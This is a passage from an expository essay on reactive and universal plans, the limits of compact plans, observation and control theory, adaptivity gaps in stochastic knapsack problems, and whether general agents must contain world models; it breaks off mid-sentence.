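Chapman answers Ginsberg's claim about the fruitcake problem with Blockhead, but the program isn't a universal plan by Ginsberg's definition. Its markers are a form of memory, so it can respond differently to identical sensor readings, and it makes many marker moves before each block move. These marker moves are a small amount of computation at run time, which Ginsberg said agents need. Chapman also had the simulated visual system read the blocks' positions from the program's data instead of finding them in an image. He wrote the program in a day and calls both it and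 the problem trivial.

Chapman wanted to defend Pengi, not universal plans. Pengi was a program he had written with Philip Agre to play a video game, and he said it used no plans at all. He thought that conventional planning took too much computation, that reactive systems did not look far enough ahead, and that combining the two would give the faults of both.

### Stored plans as caches

In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) defends universal plans on different grounds. He treats a universal plan as a cache, a store of results that saves working them out again. A cache reduces the average time needed to choose a response but takes up space. Schoppers says Ginsberg argued from one extreme, where the agent stores nothing and spends time working out each response. He finds both this extreme and its opposite undesirable, but defends using more space than Ginsberg would.

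This brings the two positions closer than the titles of their articles suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separates plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg's count applies to the first kind. Whether the second kind is worth having depends on how often the stored situations come up and how long the agent would otherwise take to plan a response. Ginsberg has doubts about the second kind too. He cites Schoppers's finding that a decision tree reduced the time needed to look up a stored plan by about 30%, and he expects most of the computing time to go to situations where nothing is stored.

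Schoppers (1994) returned to the size of complete plans in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. He rejects the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. If block A is on block B, for example, it can't also be on block C. He therefore bases his estimate on the number *w* of situations that can occur, and finds that an average plan should grow in proportion to *w*/log *w*. This is still enormous in the blocks world, where he puts *w* at roughly *N*^*N* for *N* blocks. But the universal plans his method produces there grow only as *N*^3. For 20 blocks, *N*^*N* is about 10^26 and *N*^3 is 8,000.

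Schoppers attributes the difference to variables that the agent fills in when it acts. The rules for putting A on B contain one such variable in the phrase "the top block of that stack". A plan without variables would need a separate rule for each block that might be on top. In his general formula, variables reduce the exponent of the estimate. If each action has two preconditions, each introducing a variable with eight possible values, the exponent falls from 1 to 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, an estimate of a trillion then becomes a thousand.

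A plan can be small only if the situations it covers have something in common that it can use. As Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson put it in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, "compactness means structure". They describe a reactive plan as a store of many plans, one for each state from which the agent can reach the goal. Macros and reactive plans use different kinds of structure. A designer can compress one long plan by defining one macro as two steps, the next as two copies of the first, and so on, so that ten definitions describe a plan of 1,024 steps. A reactive plan compresses a large set of overlapping plans. Bäckström and colleagues prove that neither form can always replace the other without becoming much larger.

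### Small, fast and complete

The blocks world has a great deal of structure, but other problems with short descriptions may not have enough. A planner works from a short description of what the actions do. If every such description led to a small plan that was quick to use, nobody would need to plan at run time. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström showed that such a plan is very unlikely to exist for every problem.

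They describe the world by a list of facts, each true or false, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. They call a universal plan *sound* if it only chooses actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. Their weakest completeness condition, *acceptance-completeness*, requires that an agent following the plan reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal can be reached. The route may be long and roundabout, and if the goal cannot be reached, the agent may keep acting forever.

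They also want the plan to be small and fast, which they define as having polynomial size and running time. A quantity is polynomial in the problem's size, *n*, if it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^3. Doubling *n* multiplies *n*^3 by eight but squares 2^*n*. Jonsson and Bäckström prove that if universal plans with all these properties existed for every planning problem of this kind, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse.

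The hierarchy classifies problems by the form of the question. Suppose a customer has a list of demands about the positions of many switches on a panel. The question "Is there a setting that meets every demand?" belongs to the class NP, because anyone shown a suitable setting can check it quickly. A harder question is "Can I set half the switches so that the demands are met however my opponent sets the other half?" Checking a proposed answer seems to require considering everything the opponent might do. Each further turn for one player or the other gives a new level. Complexity theorists widely believe that the levels never stop getting harder, but nobody has proved it. If the hierarchy collapsed, extra turns beyond some level would add no difficulty.

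The switches also help to explain the proof. Suppose each demand names three switch positions and is met if at least one of them holds, such as "switch 2 up, switch 5 down or switch 9 up". Deciding whether a set of such demands can be met together is the 3SAT problem, one of the hardest in NP. With *n* switches, there are 2*n* positions, so there are at most (2*n*)^3 = 8*n*^3 possible demands, or 8,000 for ten switches.

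A robot has to set the switches, each of which locks once the robot has set it, and has a checklist of all 8,000 possible demands. Each demand names three switch positions, and the robot can tick it when at least one of them holds. The goal is to have every demand ticked. Before the robot starts, somebody ticks all the demands that this customer has not made. The robot can then finish the list if and only if the customer's demands can all be met together.

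The actions and the goal are the same for every customer, and only the ticks at the start differ. One universal plan would therefore have to deal with every customer, and there are up to 2^8,000 possible lists of demands. The robot sets each switch once and ticks each demand once, so it finishes or gets stuck within 8*n*^3 + 2*n* steps. If the universal plan is small and chooses each action quickly, we can simulate the whole job quickly and see whether the robot succeeds. This would give us a fast method for 3SAT that needed only a modest amount of stored help for each number of switches. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that such a method would make the hierarchy collapse to its second level.

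The argument holds however the designers obtain the plan, even if they take centuries or receive it from an oracle that does things no computer can do. It also holds whether the plan is a table, a circuit or a set of rules, and Jonsson and Bäckström say specifically that Schoppers's variables cannot get around the result. The planning problem is also simple in other respects, since no action ever undoes a fact, no action has more than two preconditions and no solution is very long.

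But the theorem allows for some planning problems to have small, fast universal plans. The blocks world has one for the goal of putting A on B, as the four rules show. The theorem also describes how plans grow as problems get larger, so it can't tell us how large a plan a robot with ten switches would need. And it depends on an unproved belief about the hierarchy, whereas Ginsberg's count is a proven fact about functions. Its advantage over the count is that it applies to plans that a short description defines and that a planner could find.

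### What happens without one of the limits

If the plan can be large, the designers can store the first action of a shortest solution for every state. If each state is described by 40 true-or-false facts, the table has 2^40 entries, about 1.1 trillion. The designers can arrange the table as a tree that tests one fact at each branch, so the agent finds its action after 40 tests.

If the agent can take a long time to choose each action, it can run an ordinary planner before every step. The planner finds a shortest solution, outputs its first action and discards the rest. This needs only polynomial memory, and the same short program works for every problem, but choosing an action may take exponential time. Both methods are complete in the strongest sense that Jonsson and Bäckström define, since they also report immediately when the goal cannot be reached.

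If an agent plans again after every step, its planner has to find *shortest* solutions. A robot might have to turn on a lamp in a room that also has a fan. With the fan on, its planner returns "turn off the fan, turn on the lamp". With the fan off, it returns "turn on the fan, turn on the lamp". Either plan works if the robot carries it out in full, but a robot that replans after each step will switch the fan on and off forever. With shortest solutions, the number of steps left falls by one each time the robot acts.

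Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) had already shown that requiring the shortest solution can make universal planning harder. As Jonsson and Bäckström state his result, for some blocks-world goals no small, fast universal plan always gives the shortest sequence of moves, unless the kind of stored help described above exists for 3SAT.

Blocks-world problems are easy to solve if the solution doesn't have to be the shortest. When the goal specifies where every block should go, a block is misplaced if it or anything beneath it is in the wrong position, and each misplaced block has to move at least once. A simple rule is to put a block in its final position whenever possible, and otherwise to move a misplaced block from the top of a stack to the table. This rule moves each misplaced block at most twice, so it never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves.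 Finding the shortest solution is hard because it requires choosing which blocks to set aside so that as few as possible move twice. A designer can therefore store a few rules if solutions up to twice the minimum length are acceptable, but may have to leave the robot to search if it must find the shortest.

An agent can also avoid computation by acting at random. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, consider problems in which any action can be undone by a single other action. Under their universal plan, the agent repeatedly chooses at random among the states it can reach in one step, and gives up after a set number of steps. It reports success if it reaches the goal and reports that there is no solution if it gives up. A report of no solution is wrong if one exists and the agent missed it, but the designer can make this as unlikely as desired by raising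 the number of steps.

Each choice is quick and the program is tiny, but the random walk can be extremely long. With ten facts there are 1,024 states, and Jonsson and colleagues' general bound on the average length of the walk is 1,024^3/2, or about 537 million steps. They point out that some of these problems have no short solutions anyway. When they compared a random planner with a conventional one called Graphplan, neither was consistently faster. A program can try millions of random steps in a simulation and then carry out only the successful route. A robot that takes its random steps with real blocks has to make every move with its arm, so physical work replaces the computation its designers saved.

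### What arrives early and what arrives late

In the switch problem, the panel and the list of possible demands are known early, and what the customer wants is known late. Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf developed a general theory of such problems, known as *compilability*, which calls the early part fixed and the late part varying. Before the varying part arrives, someone may spend any amount of time turning the fixed part into a data structure of polynomial size. A problem is compilable if such a structure makes it possible to solve the problem in polynomial time for any varying part.

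Suppose a car manufacturer offers 300 options and has a long list of rules about which can go together, such as "the tow bar needs the larger engine or the reinforced frame". A buyer asks whether any permitted car has a sunroof. Answering this from the rules can be as hard as 3SAT, because it means finding out whether some combination of the other 299 options satisfies every rule. But there are only 300 questions of this form, so the manufacturer can answer them all in advance, however long that takes, and store the answers in 300 bits. After this preprocessing, answering a buyer's question takes only a lookup.

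Now suppose buyers can ask whether any *set* of options can go together, such as a sunroof, a tow bar and heated seats. The rules are the same, but there are 2^300 possible questions. The manufacturer can't store an answer to each, and a cleverer data structure won't help in general. We can see why by treating each of the robot's possible demands as an option, with the rule that anyone who chooses it must have one of its three switch positions. A set of these options can go together exactly when the corresponding demands can all be met, so a small structure that answered every such question quickly would again make the hierarchy collapse.

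Preprocessing can work even when there are a huge number of possible late inputs, as the 39-gate circuit for 40 sensor bits shows, but the designers have to find something the answers have in common.

*Knowledge compilation* is the practical search for forms that make such structure easy to use. In *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation*, Barrett (2004) applies it to planning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He first writes a logical formula that describes everything that can happen in a fixed number of steps, then converts it into a form in which the parts joined by "and" never share a variable.

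Two rules for a delivery robot show the idea. If it enters the lab, the door must be unlocked, and if the door is unlocked, the robot must have its badge. Both rules mention the door, so we cannot check them separately. Splitting on the state of the door gives an equivalent formula:

(door unlocked and has badge) or (door locked and stays out of lab)

The two conditions in each pair of brackets concern different things, so we can find out whether the robot can enter the lab without its badge by checking each condition once. The first alternative fails because the robot has no badge, and the second fails because the robot enters the lab, so the answer is no. Barrett's program handles costs in the same way, adding the costs of parts joined by "and" and taking the lowest cost among parts joined by "or". Finding the best plan therefore takes time proportional to the size of the compiled formula.

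Schoppers's planner needed the goal in advance, but Barrett's compiled formula accepts both the goal and the current state at run time. The designer chooses how many steps, *n*, the formula covers. If the robot can reach its current subgoal within *n* steps, the formula gives it a plan; otherwise the formula reports failure, and an ordinary planner has to find another route. At *n* = 1 the system is close to a conventional planner with simple reactions, and with a large enough *n* the formula covers every situation and every goal.

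Barrett's test problems were small. For a robot that travels between two places and has to recharge, the compiled formula grew from 44 nodes for one step to 110 for four. For a problem with three blocks, it grew from 478 to 3,976 over the same range. He compares the 3,976 nodes with the 104,976 possible sequences of four actions, but three blocks have only 13 arrangements. A plain table listing the first move from each arrangement to every other would therefore have at most 13 × 13 = 169 entries, although it would not cover goals that specify the position of only one block. Adding rules about which actions exclude each other reduced the four-step formula for three blocks from 3,976 nodes to 2,800, but slightly enlarged some of the other formulas.

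Barrett found that the size of the compiled formula depended strongly on how much the parts of a problem affect each other. If a spacecraft had ten systems that never interacted, the formula would grow only in proportion to the number of systems. In his examples, most variables affected each other, and the formula grew so fast that he recommends keeping *n* small and leaving the rest to the planner.

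## What must wait until the agent can observe?

A universal plan or a compiled formula can contain the right action for every situation, but the agent still has to find out which situation it is in. Suppose somebody spins a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and an agent has to return it to 0 by turning it any number of positions. If the agent can detect where the dial stopped, the task is trivial. If it can't, even a designer with unlimited time and memory can only pick a turn in advance, and the dial will end at 0 one time in eight.

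### Enough responses

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) derives a limit of this kind from a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator, knowing the row, picks a column. The entry in that row and column is the outcome. Ashby considers tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

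One of his tables has nine rows and three columns. The regulator has to use at least one column for three or more rows, and the outcomes in that column all differ, so it can't keep the number of possible outcomes below three. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Ashby measures *variety* as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

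variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is the *law of requisite variety*. For the dial, the rows are the positions where it might stop and the columns are the turns the agent can make. An agent that can choose between only two turns cannot reduce the eight possible final positions to fewer than four. Ashby points out that no new device or circuit could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table.

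An agent needs enough responses, but it must also match them to the disturbances. If it turned the dial at random, it would use all eight turns and achieve nothing.

### What a bit of observation is worth

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The dial's eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3 bits, and a dial that is certainly at 0 has an entropy of 0. *Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

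I(*X*; *C*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *C*)

Here H(*X* | *C*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *C*. If *X* and *C* are independent, their mutual information is 0.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use these quantities to limit what any controller can achieve. Let *X* be the state before the agent acts, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the control it chooses. Then

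H(*X*) − H(*X*′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(*X*; *C*)

where ΔH_open is the most entropy the agent could remove with an action chosen blind. Each bit it observes is worth at most one bit of extra reduction.

Turning the dial by a fixed amount only relabels the positions, so ΔH_open is 0 and a blind agent leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the agent observes one bit, such as whether the dial is between 4 and 7. If it turns the dial back four places when the answer is yes, the dial ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. That leaves 2 bits, and the bound shows that no other use of the observation could leave less. An agent that observes all 3 bits can always turn the dial back to 0, leaving no uncertainty.

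A different bit may reduce entropy by the same amount but be less useful. If the agent observes only whether the position is odd or even, it can also narrow the dial to four possible positions, but they are spread around the dial, and however the agent turns it, at least one of them is three or more places from 0. With the other bit, the agent can choose its turns so that the dial always ends within two places of 0. A dial that is certain to be stuck at 5 has zero entropy, so low entropy doesn't mean that the agent has succeeded. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to reduce entropy as a prerequisite for control.

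Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a short proof. Once the agent has observed, it is like a blind agent facing a narrower range of possibilities. Its uncertainty about the state has fallen to H(*X* | *C*) on average, and its action can remove at most ΔH_open more. The total reduction is therefore at most H(*X*) − H(*X* | *C*) + ΔH_open, where H(*X*) − H(*X* | *C*) is the mutual information between *X* and *C*.

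Nothing the agent calculates from its observation can carry more information about the state than the observation did, however long it computes. Learning doesn't remove limits of this kind. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) makes this point about related limits on how well feedback can suppress disturbances, which apply to controllers trained by reinforcement learning as well as to simpler ones.

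Poor processing can waste information, though. Suppose a room's temperature is off target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the thermometer has independent errors of the same size, both following a bell curve. A controller that corrects by the full reading cancels the deviation but adds the thermometer's error, so the room is typically as far off target as before. If it corrects by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4 degrees. The thermometer supplies half a bit of information, and this correction uses all of it. Touchette and Lloyd give the formula for the best fraction, which depends only on the typical sizes of the deviation and the error. The designers can therefore calculate the fraction in advance, but the controller can't apply it until it has the reading.

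### Doing without observation

Some actions reduce uncertainty without observation. If the designers fit a stop at position 0, the agent can turn the dial back far enough to reach the stop from any starting position. ΔH_open is then 3 bits, and the agent needs no sensor. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blunts blows without detecting them, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch the opponent closely. Hardware can replace observation in such cases, much as the compass walkers' legs replaced computation.

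Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term in the bound, ΔH_open, as the most entropy a blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, which can be more than it removes from the actual one. Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions and the agent has two buttons. The red button moves the dial to 0 if it is at 0 or 1, and otherwise leaves it alone. The blue button moves the dial to 0 if it is at 2 or 3, but from 0 it moves the dial to 2, and from 1 to 3. Pressed blind, either button removes only 0.5 of the original 2 bits. An agent that observes which half the dial is in can always get it to 0, so one bit of observation raises the amount removed from 0.5 bits to 2. The bound still holds because the red button removes a whole bit when the dial is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which makes the limit 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

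The bound applies to one observation followed by one action. If it had time, an agent with a one-bit sensor could observe the eight-position dial again after each turn and get it to 0 in three rounds.

In some systems, the agent has to keep observing. Touchette and Lloyd simulate the *logistic map*, a rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*) at each step. With *r* = 3.7825, tiny differences in *x* grow until *x* could be almost anywhere. In their simulation, a controller that observed *x* at each step and made small changes to *r* held *x* near 0.74 from step 50 to step 150. As soon as the controller stopped, *x* began to wander again.

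If small differences in a system's state double at every step, uncertainty about the state grows by one bit per step, and the agent has to observe at least one bit per step to stop that growth. A designer who had measured the starting state to one part in a thousand could plan only about ten steps ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, to about the full range of possible states.

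### Plans that branch

Planning researchers make a similar distinction. A *conformant* plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state the agent might be in, without any observations. A *contingent* plan branches according to what the agent observes.

A conformant plan can remove uncertainty without any observation. Suppose a delivery robot is at one of five positions in a corridor, numbered from the left, but doesn't know which. If it moves left four times, it will end up at position 1, because a robot already there just pushes against the wall. Bonet and Geffner's *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) treats this kind of problem as a search through *belief states*, which are sets of states the agent might be in, or probability distributions over them. The robot's belief state starts as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, shrinks to {1, 2, 3, 4} after one move and is {1}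 after four.

The robot must now deliver a parcel to either room A or room B, depending on its label. Any fixed sequence of moves leaves the parcel in the same place whatever the label is, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two labels. The contingent plan "read the label, then take the parcel to that room" always works.

The designer can write both branches years before anyone posts the parcel, and only the choice between them has to wait until the agent observes. But a plan that branches on ten yes-or-no observations can have 2^10 = 1,024 branches, and the same exponential growth made universal plans so large. Alternatively, the agent can plan again after each observation and work out only the branch it is on.

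### When a fixed plan does nearly as well

A fixed plan can still be worth having if it is only somewhat worse than one that reacts. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák (2008) propose measuring the loss by the *adaptivity gap*. For each instance of a problem, they divide the expected value of the best policy that reacts to observations by that of the best policy that fixes everything in advance. The adaptivity gap is the largest such ratio over all instances. It compares the best policies of each kind, however hard they are to find, so it measures only the value of information.

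In the stochastic knapsack problem, an agent packs items of known value and uncertain size into a knapsack of fixed capacity. It discovers an item's size only by packing it, and it has to stop when an item doesn't fit. The same problem arises when a robot has an hour to do as many jobs as it can. One of Dean and colleagues' examples, converted into minutes, has three jobs worth one point each:

| Job | Duration |
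|---|---|
| 1 | 12 or 36 minutes, equally likely |
| 2 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | 24 or 54 minutes, equally likely |

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Job 1 always fits, and job 2 fits half the time, so the robot earns an average of 1.5 points. A robot that can react also starts with job 1. If job 1 took 12 minutes, it does job 2, which exactly fills the rest of the hour. If job 1 took 36 minutes, it tries job 3, which has an even chance of fitting. This robot earns an average of 1.75 points, which is 7/6 of what the fixed order earns.

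Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio can never exceed 4. For each job, they take the average of its duration capped at one hour. The capped durations of the jobs a robot attempts add up to at most two hours, because the jobs it finishes fit in one hour and the job that overruns counts as at most one more. The robot has to choose each job before finding out how long it takes, so it can't systematically choose jobs that turn out shorter than their own averages. The average capped durations of the jobs it attempts therefore also add up to at most two hours in expectation, however it reacts.

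This limits how much any reactive policy can earn, and a simple fixed policy earns at least a quarter of that limit. The fixed policy reduces the value of any job that might not fit even in an empty hour, then ranks jobs by value divided by average capped duration. The robot works down the list, unless one job is so valuable that the robot should do only that job.

Nobody has found an instance in which a fixed order loses a factor of 4. Dean and colleagues gave one with a ratio close to 5/4, and Zohar Barak and Inbal Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the largest known ratio to about 1.37, so the worst-case ratio is between about 1.37 and 4. Although a fixed order can perform worse, it is much easier to store. Dean and colleagues describe a family of instances in which the best reactive policy for 20 items is a decision tree with at least 184,756 leaves, whereas a fixed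 order is a list of 20 items.

### When it does badly

The limit of 4 depends on several assumptions. The agent knows the probability of each possible size, and the sizes are independent. The agent can't take an item back once it has started packing it, and if an item doesn't fit, the agent loses only that item's value.

In another version of the problem, an overrun loses everything. Barak and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a drone that collects valuable samples and loses them all if its battery runs out. They show that the gap is then between 2 and 8.47. Much of the benefit can come from a few observations. A policy that checks the total size packed so far just once can earn up to 1.69 times as much as the best fixed policy, and they prove that this figure is exact. They study small numbers of observations because medical tests, sensor readings and prompts to language models all take money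 or time.

Letting the robot cancel jobs makes a far bigger difference. Dean and colleagues consider *n* jobs worth one point each, which are equally likely to take no time or slightly longer than the whole period. Without cancellation, no policy can average more than one point, because the first long job uses up the remaining time. If the robot can abandon any job that doesn't finish at once, it averages *n*/2 points, or 50 points with 100 jobs.

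It matters just as much that the jobs' durations are independent. Suppose 100 jobs are worth one point each, but only one of them will fit in the hour, and the robot doesn't know which. Another job is worth nothing and takes between 1 and 100 seconds, and the number of seconds is the number of the job that will fit. A robot that does the worthless job first and then chooses the job its duration identifies always earns the point, while a robot that follows a fixed order earns it one time in 100. With 1,000 jobs and a finer clock, the adaptive robot would do 1,000 times better.

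In the original knapsack problem, by contrast, finishing a job reveals only how much time is left and nothing about the other jobs. A job that offered good value per hour before is usually still a sensible choice. A fixed plan does badly when an observation changes which action is right, and the loss can grow without limit as the number of actions that could turn out to be right increases.

The time left sometimes matters more, as in *stochastic orienteering*, where each job is in a different place and the robot has to travel between them. *Algorithms and Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic k-TSP* (2019) reports two results on this problem by other researchers. Fixed policies can stay within a factor proportional to log log *B* of the best reactive policy, where *B* is the total budget for travel and work, but no constant factor is enough. This loss also grows without limit, but very slowly. For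 a budget of a million units, log log *B* is only about 4.3 with logarithms to base 2.

Some problems have no sensible fixed plan to compare with. In Dean and colleagues' example, a company buys some storage bins at a discount before it knows how large its goods are, and buys more at a higher price once it knows. All the goods have to be stored, so the second purchase has to depend on their sizes.

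## Must an agent that accepts new tasks contain a model of its world?

An agent needs some way to connect its observations with the right actions. If its task never changes, that connection may be very simple. The vacuum cleaner used only one short rule. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that far more capable machines could also work without an internal model.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, each dealing with the world directly through perception and action, instead of being divided into processing units that pass representations to one another. One activity might steer away from obstacles, for example, while another headed for open space. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at the corridor again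 doesn't have to store a description of it. He adds that such a robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and that only an observer attributes a central representation to it (quoted in the blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug*, 2013).

A robot can find out what the corridor is like now by looking again, but it can't observe what would happen if it did something else. It may need to predict that when somebody gives it a task its designers didn't anticipate.

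### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had earlier made almost the opposite claim to Brooks's in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), the paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people still disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

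*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) reconstructs the argument. A system is in some state, a regulator chooses a response, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

Suppose a regulator returns the eight-position dial to 0 from every position except 5, and from 5 leaves it at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is then 1 with probability 1/16, and the entropy is about 0.34 bits. The regulator could reduce the entropy to zero by always choosing 0, the more common outcome overall. The same reasoning shows that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never produces two different outcomes from the same state. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity.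 The simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response for each state, which is why they call it a model of the system.

This is a very weak notion of a model. If the dial has a stop at 0, a regulator can turn it back seven places every time. It has one response for each state, always the same one, so it counts as a model of the dial even though it contains nothing about where the dial is. Wentworth gives the example of a regulator that copies the state to its output. The proof assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it doesn't have to work anything out.

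*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the result doesn't cover every good regulator, because a regulator with needless randomness can be just as successful. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the theorem correct but trivial.

Wentworth first makes some smaller repairs, giving the regulator observations instead of the state itself and having it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that works out the probability of each state from its observations and chooses a response using only those probabilities. But it needn't go through those steps, just as the patrolling robot didn't need a separate module to choose when to charge.

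### Observe now, learn the task later

Wentworth's main repair changes the order in which information arrives. The regulator first makes some observations and decides what to keep. Later, it learns which of many problems it must solve, and it can use only what it kept and the new information to do so.

Suppose the delivery robot passes ten doors on its morning patrol and sees which are locked. If its only job is to deliver through door 1, it needs to keep only one bit, which records whether that door is locked. If people may send it to any of the ten rooms in the afternoon, it has to keep ten bits, because any two different patterns of locked doors differ at some door, and somebody may ask for the room behind it.

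The robot may also have to remember how sure it was. Suppose it only glimpsed a door, and the probability that the door is locked, given what it saw, is either 0.7 or 0.9. Later it has to choose between trying the door and taking a longer route. If trying the door saves ten minutes when it is open and wastes five when it is locked, the longer route is better at both probabilities, so the robot could have forgotten which one it was. If a locked door wastes only two minutes, trying it saves an average of 1.6 minutes at a probability of 0.7 and loses an average of 0.8 minutes at 0.9. A robot that might face this choice has to remember which probability it was.

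Wentworth proves a general version of this. He assumes the tasks are varied enough that any two sets of observations leading to different probabilities for the state of the world have different best actions on at least one task. The smallest summary of the observations that still allows the best decision on every task is then the full set of probabilities, in some encoding. The summary has to distinguish observations that lead to different probabilities, because some task requires different actions for them, but it can drop all other differences between observations because they never change the best action.

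The result depends on memory being limited. A robot with unlimited memory could store a video of its whole patrol, which would contain all the information it needed, and leave the video uninterpreted until somebody gave it a task. That person would then have to wait while the robot interpreted it. Wentworth also assumes that the agent makes the best possible decisions, which few real agents do.

### Goals, depth and failure

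In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) respond directly to Brooks by asking what an agent's choices reveal about its world if the agent is merely competent at a wide range of goals. They do not assume that the agent has limited memory or makes perfect decisions.

The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. It always observes the current state. There is no reward function. The agent is a deterministic, goal-conditioned policy that can use the full history so far.

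The simplest goals are to bring about one of a set of situations now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of these, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes six steps, each with a required result, and reporting the fault is a single subgoal, the goal has depth 6.

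The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 has to achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that the same δ holds for all goals up to some depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. Anyone with access to the policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

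|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), and at most 0.14 if it may be only half as successful (δ = 0.5). An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best policy must still contain enough information to estimate the probability to within 0.10, if it maintains that success rate for goals up to depth 5,001. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

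### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two predictions. Suppose a robot opens a sticky door with probability 0.7 each time it pushes. For some number *k*, the robot's goal is either to turn left now and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next ten pushes, or to turn right now and then have it open on more than *k*. The robot has to return to the door before each push but has no deadline.

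The robot's first turn commits it to one of the alternatives. With *k* = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so a perfect robot turns right. With *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it turns left. Dividing the 7 at which it switches by the 10 pushes gives 0.7, the probability we wanted. We only needed the robot's first move for each value of *k*, so it never had to touch the door.

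A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose either alternative as long as its chance of success is at least half the other's. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which puts the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Each push adds two subgoals and the first turn adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. The depth of 51 in the calculation above corresponds to 25 pushes.

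A robot built for one of these goals would need far less information. If *k* is always 3, it should turn right whenever the probability is above about 0.355. Designers who know the probability is above that can install "turn right" and discard everything else they know about the door. A robot that accepts the goal for any value of *k* has to switch actions at the right value of *k*.

The robot also has to commit before it first pushes the door, so the information must already be in the agent when the goal arrives. If the robot could try the door for a while before choosing, it could start with no information and learn the probability during the task. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn while acting wherever nobody can learn a good enough model beforehand.

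### Agents that look one step ahead

For *n* = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no better formula exists for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve on the next step.

To pursue such a goal, an agent needs to find the action most likely to bring about one of the desired states immediately, but it doesn't need to know how likely. If pushing and pulling a door both open it with probability 0.9, a robot that always pushes is choosing as well as possible. The same would be true if both probabilities were 0.1, so we can't tell from its choices which world it is in. Richens and colleagues use worlds in which every action has the same effects to show that a myopic agent's choices are compatible with any value of any one transition probability.

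Some behaviours of Brooks's robots may have been of this kind, and if so, the theorem for deeper goals would not apply to them. It also doesn't apply to agents that do only one thing, such as the car-painting robot, however many steps the job takes.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

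They used simpler goals than those in the proof. For the sticky door, such a goal might be that it either opens several times in a row or stays shut once. A perfect robot prefers three openings in a row (probability 0.34) to one failure to open (0.30), but prefers one failure to four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices alone show that the probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

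The mean error fell as the agents had more training and as the researchers used deeper goals:

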